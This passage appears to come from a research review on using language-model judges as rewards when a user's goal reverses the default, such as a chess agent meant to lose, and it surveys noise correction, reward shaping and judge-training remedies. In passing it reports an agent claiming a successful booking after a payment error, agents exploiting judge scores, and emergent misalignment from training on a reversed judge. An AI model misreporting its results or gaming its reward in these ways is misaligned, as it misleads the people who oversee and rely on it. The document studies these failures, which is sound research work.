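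*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the usual premise for training on an imperfect reward, which is that raising a good proxy should also raise the true reward. With the judge that ignores the chess user, this holds at first. The agent learns to play legally and sensibly, and both rewards rise, so a check early in training would show that the judge is useful. Later, nearly all the agent's games are legal and sensible, so most comparisons are between wins and close losses. These contested cases were 10% of the original pairs but now supply most of the reward signal, and the judge is wrong on all of them.

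### Random errors and consistent ones

Repeating a judgement reduces random error. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, so that one wrong verdict does not make another more likely. If it assesses the same pair 25 times and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when 13 or more verdicts are wrong. The probability of this is

Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(25−*k*), for *k* from 13 to 25,

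where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* verdicts are wrong. The sum is 1.7%, compared with 30% for a single verdict. Five verdicts would already reduce the error to 16%.

Suppose a judge is also right on 70% of contested pairs, but it always follows the user on seven of the ten and always reverts on the other three. Asking 25 times gives 25 identical answers for each pair, so the majority is still wrong on those three. A judge that always reverts is still wrong on all ten. If a judge reverts at random 70% of the time on a given pair, taking the majority of 25 answers raises the error rate from 70% to about 98%.

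High agreement between repeated verdicts is therefore no evidence that a judge follows the user. Gemma-4-31B, for example, almost always repeated its own scores but changed many more of them when the scale was reversed.

Training averages over many verdicts even if nobody takes a vote, so random errors tend to cancel in the same way. If researchers know the error rates, they can also correct for them directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems by wrongly rewarding 10% of incorrect answers and withholding the reward from 20% of correct ones. One of its corrections replaces each reward with

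corrected reward = (observed reward − *ρ*₀) ÷ (1 − *ρ*₀ − *ρ*₁),

where *ρ*₀ is the rate of false rewards and *ρ*₁ the rate of missed ones. A reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0. Models trained with the correction came close to those trained on clean rewards.

The denominator equals *J*, so the correction is impossible when the judge is uninformative and *J* is zero. When *J* is negative, the correction reverses the reward. A judge that was always wrong would therefore be as useful as a perfect one, if the researchers knew this. But the correction assumes one error rate for all good answers and one for all bad answers. The judge that ignores the chess user is right on 90 pairs and wrong on 10, so reversing all its verdicts would make it wrong on the 90. To repair it, someone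 would have to know which pairs are contested.

### When a bad judge cannot change the best policy

In one arrangement, the agent gets a correct reward from another source, and the judge only adds hints about progress. Even if every hint is wrong, the best behaviour stays the same. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell to hints from a language model.

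The judge gives each state of the task, such as a position in a game, a score Φ. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its true reward plus

hint = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This method is called potential-based reward shaping. Nearly everything cancels when the hints are added up, because each state's score enters positively when the agent arrives and negatively when it leaves. Over *T* steps the total is

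*γ*^*T* × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

Suppose the agent passes through three states that the judge scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0, with *γ* at 0.9. The first hint is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.61. The second is 0.9 × 0 − 0.9, or −0.9, which is discounted to −0.81 because it comes one step later. The total is −0.2, the negative of the first score. The middle state's score cancels out, so the agent gains nothing overall by seeking out a state that the judge overrates.

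If the task continues indefinitely and the scores are bounded, the contribution of the last state shrinks to zero. Every policy (rule for choosing actions) that starts from the same state then gets the same total from the hints, so the best policy under the true reward is still the best. Hounwanou and colleagues checked this on a task with three states and four possible policies, and found that even scores 10 to 20 times as large as the reward did not change which policy was best.

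The guarantee has several limits. The most important for an unusual objective is that it needs a true reward that already expresses what the user wants. If the judge is the only source of reward, as in the experiments with GPT-3, the guarantee does not help, because every policy would be equally good with hints alone. Users often turn to a judge because they cannot write down a reward, so those who most need the guarantee may be unable to use it.

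It also doesn't apply when the judge's scores are used directly as rewards. If the chess program earns Φ for each position it reaches, and the judge scores winning positions highly, the program can collect those scores and never lose them. Hounwanou and colleagues make the same point about Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward code.

In tasks that end, the judge's score for the final state can change which policy is best. Suppose a close loss earns a true reward of 1 and a win earns 0, but the judge scores the final position of a win at 2 and that of a loss at 0. If *γ* is close to 1, the win is worth about 2 in total and the loss about 1, apart from the shared starting score, so the agent should learn to win. The designer can prevent this by setting the score of every final state to zero. In the three-state task, a score of 1 for every state lowered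 the best policy's value from 0.90 to 0.71, because the final state contributed 0.81. With a final score of zero, the value would have been −0.10.

Changing subgoals can break the cancellation too. In this framework, a language model gives the agent a series of subgoals, and Φ measures progress toward the current one. Hounwanou and colleagues state the guarantee for any schedule of subgoals, but when the subgoal changes, their formula scores both states in that step against the old one. The next step starts from the state where the previous step ended but scores it against the new subgoal, so the two terms don't fully cancel. The remainder amounts to a bonus for finishing each subgoal, which would favour the default if the subgoals serve it. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

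Finally, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not whether the agent will find it. Misleading hints can steer the agent away from the right behaviour throughout training. Even without them, training seldom reinforces a departure from the default that the agent rarely tries. The researchers left out the hints when they trained agents on a larger task because scoring every step was too slow. They have therefore not shown how much hints from a real model help or harm.

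### Have recent judges trained agents on reversed objectives?

The closest test is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studied how training a model on a narrow fault can make it misbehave much more widely. The experimenters prompted one model to reward inaccurate answers and another to reward accurate ones, then used these judges to train reasoning models. All but one of the trained models eventually earned nearly the maximum reward.

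A judge that reverted to rewarding accurate answers would also give high rewards, so a high reward alone does not prove that the judge followed its reversed criterion. But rewarding incorrect answers made the models misbehave more broadly, which suggests that the judge did follow it, since this would be surprising if it had been rewarding accuracy. A judge that follows a reversed criterion may therefore also teach misbehavior that the user did not ask for. The experiment covered only single answers, and a judge assessing a long series of actions has more opportunities to revert.

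Other work trains agents on unusual objectives without reversing a default goal. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) includes users who want no questions, questions only in Italian, or questions without commas. The reward for each preference is 1 or 0, and most of the preferences are easy to check. A judge is unlikely to favour questions with commas, so success on such preferences is weak evidence that agents can learn goals that contradict the judge's standards.

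In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model writes code for an additional reward that expresses the user's preference, while a programmer supplies the reward for the task. This division suits a user who wants the usual task done in a particular way. If the user wanted the opposite result, the task reward would act as *d* in the mixture, and the additional reward would have to outweigh it.

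No published experiment appears to have used a judge from 2025 or 2026 to train an agent on a reversed objective over whole trajectories. The prediction that a reverting judge would teach the default is therefore an inference from measured verdicts on single outputs, the mathematics of the reward, and training runs in which the errors were random. A direct test could repeat the comparison of "Push-Over" and "Competitive" with a recent judge, state each goal in one sentence without examples, and count the points with a program.

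## What makes models and judges keep to an unusual instruction?

Developers can train a model on cases where the usual answer is wrong, or change how they prompt and score with an existing model. Both approaches have produced gains, but mostly with small models or artificial rules. None of the six remedies described here was tested on a goal that reverses the default.

The easiest changes are to the prompt. One solved example stopped PaLM's decline on Redefine, and a structured prompt helped open models with altered puzzles, although the best of these models still failed more than 40% of the time.

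### Training with arbitrary labels

Instruction tuning left Flan-PaLM unable to follow flipped labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) proposed a second round of training to fix this. They noted that ordinary training prompts define the task twice, once through the instruction and labels and again through the examples. If a prompt asks for the sentiment of a review and labels its examples "positive" and "negative", a model can answer without using the examples.

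Symbol tuning removes the instruction and replaces the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the model can work out the task only from the examples. The training used 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols, including numbers and strings of letters. In the log-odds illustration, the model has no prior for or against an arbitrary label, so the training rewards it for giving weight to the examples.

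Symbol tuning made models follow examples with flipped labels more often, although the training had included no flipped labels. The tests used six new datasets, with four examples of each label, and scored answers against the flipped labels. The average score rose by 26.5 points in the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 points at 62 billion and 34.0 points at 540 billion.

Even after these gains, average accuracy was not significantly above guessing. The models followed the flipped labels well on some datasets and poorly on others. Overall, they did about as well as PaLM had before instruction tuning, or somewhat better, so symbol tuning mostly restored an ability that instruction tuning had weakened.

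When Wei and colleagues mixed symbol data with ordinary instruction data, a share of about 16% symbol data gave most of the benefit on tasks with arbitrary labels, but the models followed flipped labels better as the share rose further. As a result, the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels, where its prior had been useful. The larger models gained up to 4 points on those tasks.

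Symbol tuning trains a model to learn from examples, using prompts that contain no instructions. There is therefore little reason to expect it to make the model better at following an unusual goal stated in one sentence. It might help when users can supply labeled examples of what they want, as they did in the negotiation experiment.

### Pairs that differ in one condition

Training can also target the condition that changes the answer. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tried this with Certo, a model built on Qwen3-4B that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text.

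Certo's original design reads the situation, the rules and one candidate action together. This is slow when there are many actions, so the researchers also built a version that processes each action separately and stores the result. The faster version lost most of its ability to apply rules. With 17 actions to choose from, it picked the action required by the rule only 24% of the time, compared with 100% for the original.

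To repair the model, they trained it on pairs of situations that differ in one condition. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline. Only one of the two requests is past the deadline, so the right action changes from releasing the payment to denying it. The list of actions the model chooses from always includes the tempting but forbidden one.

After this training, the model got both situations right in 98.7% of 150 new pairs, up from 30%. Scoring whole pairs is stricter than scoring single answers, because a model that always releases the payment gets half of the single answers right but none of the pairs. The trained model also handled new wordings of the rules almost perfectly and chose correctly in 73% of cases that combined two kinds of rule it had learned separately.

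Within each pair, only the facts change and the rule stays the same, so the model may have learned a general pattern, such as denying late requests, without reading the rule. Rajput and colleagues point out that the decisive test would keep the facts fixed and change only the rule, but they did not run it. That is the relevant test for an unusual objective, because the standard changes while the behaviour to be judged stays the same.

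The gain also did not clearly carry over to rules written by people. On 36 short questions about insurance, policies and contracts, the faster version scored 50.0% both before and after the training, while the original design scored 86.1%. When the researchers replaced part of the artificial training data with real text (questions about privacy policies), accuracy on contract questions fell by 9 to 16 points. They could not tell whether the new text or the loss of artificial examples caused the fall.

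The original design did better on the short questions, which suggests that a judge should read the criterion together with the behaviour it is judging. Most language-model judges already do this, so the training may help them less than it helped the faster version.

### Training a judge to follow a stated principle

A reward model usually learns one set of preferences from a fixed collection of human choices. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one that instead follows a principle written in the prompt. It receives the principle with a question and several responses, then reasons in writing before it scores and ranks the responses.

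The researchers wrote 200 principles, using 150 for training and 50 for testing. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 rankings, rewarding it for matching the reference ranking. The reward fell more when the model put a much better response below a much worse one than when it swapped two of similar quality.

Their test, RABench, contains 1,002 rankings based on the 50 unused principles. Four language models set the reference rankings, and two people checked each one. The table shows the percentage of response pairs that each judge ordered correctly.

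| Judge | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9 |
| Same training, but no principles in training or testing | 67.4 |
| Training by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |

Imitation training made the model worse than it was before, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. GPT-4.1, which had no special training, did slightly better than RewardAnything, but it was also one of the four models used to set the reference rankings.

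A judge that never saw a principle still ordered 67.4% of the pairs correctly. So on many pairs, general quality or some other habit of the judge leads to the same answer as the principle, which is unsurprising because the principles include favouring clear language, coherent reasoning and an encouraging tone. Some of the judge's remaining errors could fall on pairs where the principle conflicts with the judge's usual standards, and the overall score would not show this.

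Yu and colleagues also used the judge as the only source of reward for another copy of Qwen3-8B. Under the written principle, the model should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. After training, it refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals. This shows that a written principle can guide training, but again most judges would already approve of the goal, and Yu and colleagues did not ask the judge to prefer worse answers.

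On another benchmark, the judge did better when the principle ranked its priorities and presented them as structured rules. This may also help with unusual goals. For example, the chess user could state that losing gracefully comes first and playing sensibly comes second, so that the judge does not have to rank them itself.

### Giving credit only for what is there

A judge can also undermine a criterion by crediting a response for something it lacks. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied.

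To measure how common this is, the researchers had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required from 1,000 responses that a judge had credited. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have. The judges may have been rewarding what usually makes a medical answer look good, although careless reading could produce the same result.

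MetaRubric changes both the training questions and the scoring. It pairs each question with a copy in which one relevant fact differs, such as a patient's age, and gives the copy its own rubric. For every criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

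If a judge gives a response 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage, the response scores at most 0.1. The system also rewrites unclear criteria between stages of training and gives more weight to criteria the model often fails.

Fan and Yoon report that this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over a standard training method with a fixed judge. The gain over the best other training method they tried was much smaller.

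| Model | Standard method | Best other method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

Removing the checks on evidence lowered the score by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be noise. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they always kept the paired questions, so the effect of the pairs is unknown.

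The limit on rewriting may be the most useful part for an unusual goal. The system accepts a new wording only if it keeps the meaning of the original criterion and brings the judge closer to a panel of reference judgements. This could stop an unusual criterion from drifting back towards the default over many revisions. The limit would fail if the models reviewing the wording had the same default as the judge.

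### Averaging scores from both scale directions

Changing how a judge scores requires no training. After their audit of reversed rating scales, Kim and colleagues proposed averaging a judge's ordinary score with its score on the reversed scale, converted back to the ordinary scale. The average agreed better with human ratings than the ordinary score alone in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On benchmarks with a correct choice, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations. The gains were small. For example, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 82.8% to 85.9%.

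Two scores may be better than one even if both use the same scale, so the researchers compared the mixed average with two ordinary scores and with two reversed ones, using four open judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 judge-benchmark pairs. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two ordinary scores by 2.8 points but two reversed scores by only 0.2. The gain there seems to come from using the reversed scale, and mixing the two scales seems to add little.

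Averaging also doesn't correct a judge that applies the scale correctly but ignores the goal. Suppose the user wants the program to lose, but the judge rates a crushing win over a beginner as excellent. It gives the win a 5 on the usual scale and a 1 on the reversed one, which converts to 5, so the average is still 5.

### Rewriting the rubric to fit known outcomes

A judge of agents has to tell whether a task succeeded, and a confident final message can mislead it. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the judge's rubric using trajectories whose outcomes they knew. Their method, RubricForge, works as follows:

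1. The judge assesses a set of trajectories with a general rubric.
2. A language model looks at the wrong verdicts, together with the true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure.
3. The method keeps the rubric that agrees best with the outcomes of a separate set of trajectories.
4. The judge applies that rubric to new trajectories without seeing their outcomes.

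On simulated customer-service tasks, the new rubric reduced the number of failed trajectories that the judge passed from 9 to 6 out of 52. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. In one of the three corrected cases, an agent reported a successful booking after the booking tool had returned a payment error.

The evidence for an improvement is weak. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three test trajectories, and the new one was right on all three. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either rubric, there would be a 25% chance (2 × 0.5³) that all three favoured the same one. With either rubric, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successful trajectories. On a simulated shopping task, the number of failures the judge wrongly passed fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

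Unlike the other remedies, this one could infer an unusual goal from marked outcomes. The chess user could mark close losses as successes and crushing wins as failures, and the method would look for a rubric that separates the two groups. It would need enough marked games, and without any it uses its general rubric. The judge could also revert to its default standard when reading the new rubric, as it could with the user's own words.

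### Which models and tasks the tests covered

The table shows what each set of experiments covered. The last column lists what the researchers changed so that the right answer would differ.

| Remedy | Models | Material | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol tuning | 8 to 540 billion parameters | Public classification datasets | Labels in the examples |
| Pairs differing in one condition | 4 billion | Mostly artificial rules | A fact in the situation |
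| RewardAnything | 8 billion | 200 written principles | The principle, within ordinary standards of quality |
| MetaRubric | 8 billion or fewer | Medical questions | A fact in the question |
| Averaging both scale directions | 27 to 122 billion, and three OpenAI models | Five public benchmarks | The numbers on the scale |
| Rubric revision | 7 billion | Simulated customer service and shopping | Nothing |

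Only symbol tuning and averaging have results from large models, and the symbol-tuned models date from 2023. The 98.7% result for paired situations comes from artificial rules. A strong judge from 2026 may need none of this training, since GPT-6.1-sol already followed an explicit rule for combining criteria. That doesn't show whether it would follow a reversed goal, but a user can test this.

### A check to run before trusting a judge

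The following check combines the contrast between an ordinary and a negated instruction with the repeated run from the audit of rating scales.

1. Collect pairs of behaviours on which the user's objective and the default disagree. For the chess user, each pair contains a close loss and a crushing win against a beginner. A person or a program, not the judge, should confirm which one the user prefers.
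2. Give the judge the default criterion, such as preferring the stronger play, and record its choices.
3. Reverse the criterion so that it states the user's objective, and ask about the same pairs again.
4. Count a flip when the judge chooses the win under the default criterion and the loss under the user's.
5. Repeat both runs without changing anything, and count how many choices change anyway.

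The order of the two behaviours should vary at random between runs, because some judges favour whichever is listed first, or whichever is listed second. A judge that picks at random will then flip in the required direction on about a quarter of the pairs, while one that always reverts to its default answer will never flip. Asking for a choice between two behaviours also avoids the problem in the medical test, where an answer could fail both a criterion and its reverse.

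Suppose the judge flips on 41 of 50 pairs, or 82%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be noticeably different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of pairs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* at 0.82 and *n* at 50, it runs from about 69% to 90%. If the judge flipped on 164 of 200 pairs, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to between 76% and 87%. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so 50 pairs taken from a handful of games would tell the user less.

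Each flip requires the judge to choose correctly under the user's criterion, so it chose wrongly on at most 9 of the 50 pairs. The weight of the default in the reward, *w*, is therefore at most 0.18, though it could be as high as 0.31 at the lower end of the interval. Even then, 1 − 2*w* would be at least 0.38, so the reward would still favour losing on average.

The repeated runs help show whether the nine failures are consistent or random. If only 2 of the 50 choices change when the judge is run again with the user's criterion, most of the failures are probably consistent, and a majority vote would not fix them. If 12 choices change, more of the failures are likely to be random. If choices change as often on a plain repeat as after the criterion is reversed, there is no evidence that the judge is responding to the criterion.

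It also matters whether the failing pairs have something in common, such as coming from long games. The user could rewrite the criterion to address the failures, but should then test it on new pairs, because wording chosen to fit nine known cases may not work on others.

A good result at the start may not last through training, because the agent's behaviour changes. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with a fixed judge, the model's reward rose while a panel of three stronger models scored its answers lower. The user should therefore repeat the check during training, with pairs drawn from the agent's latest behaviour.
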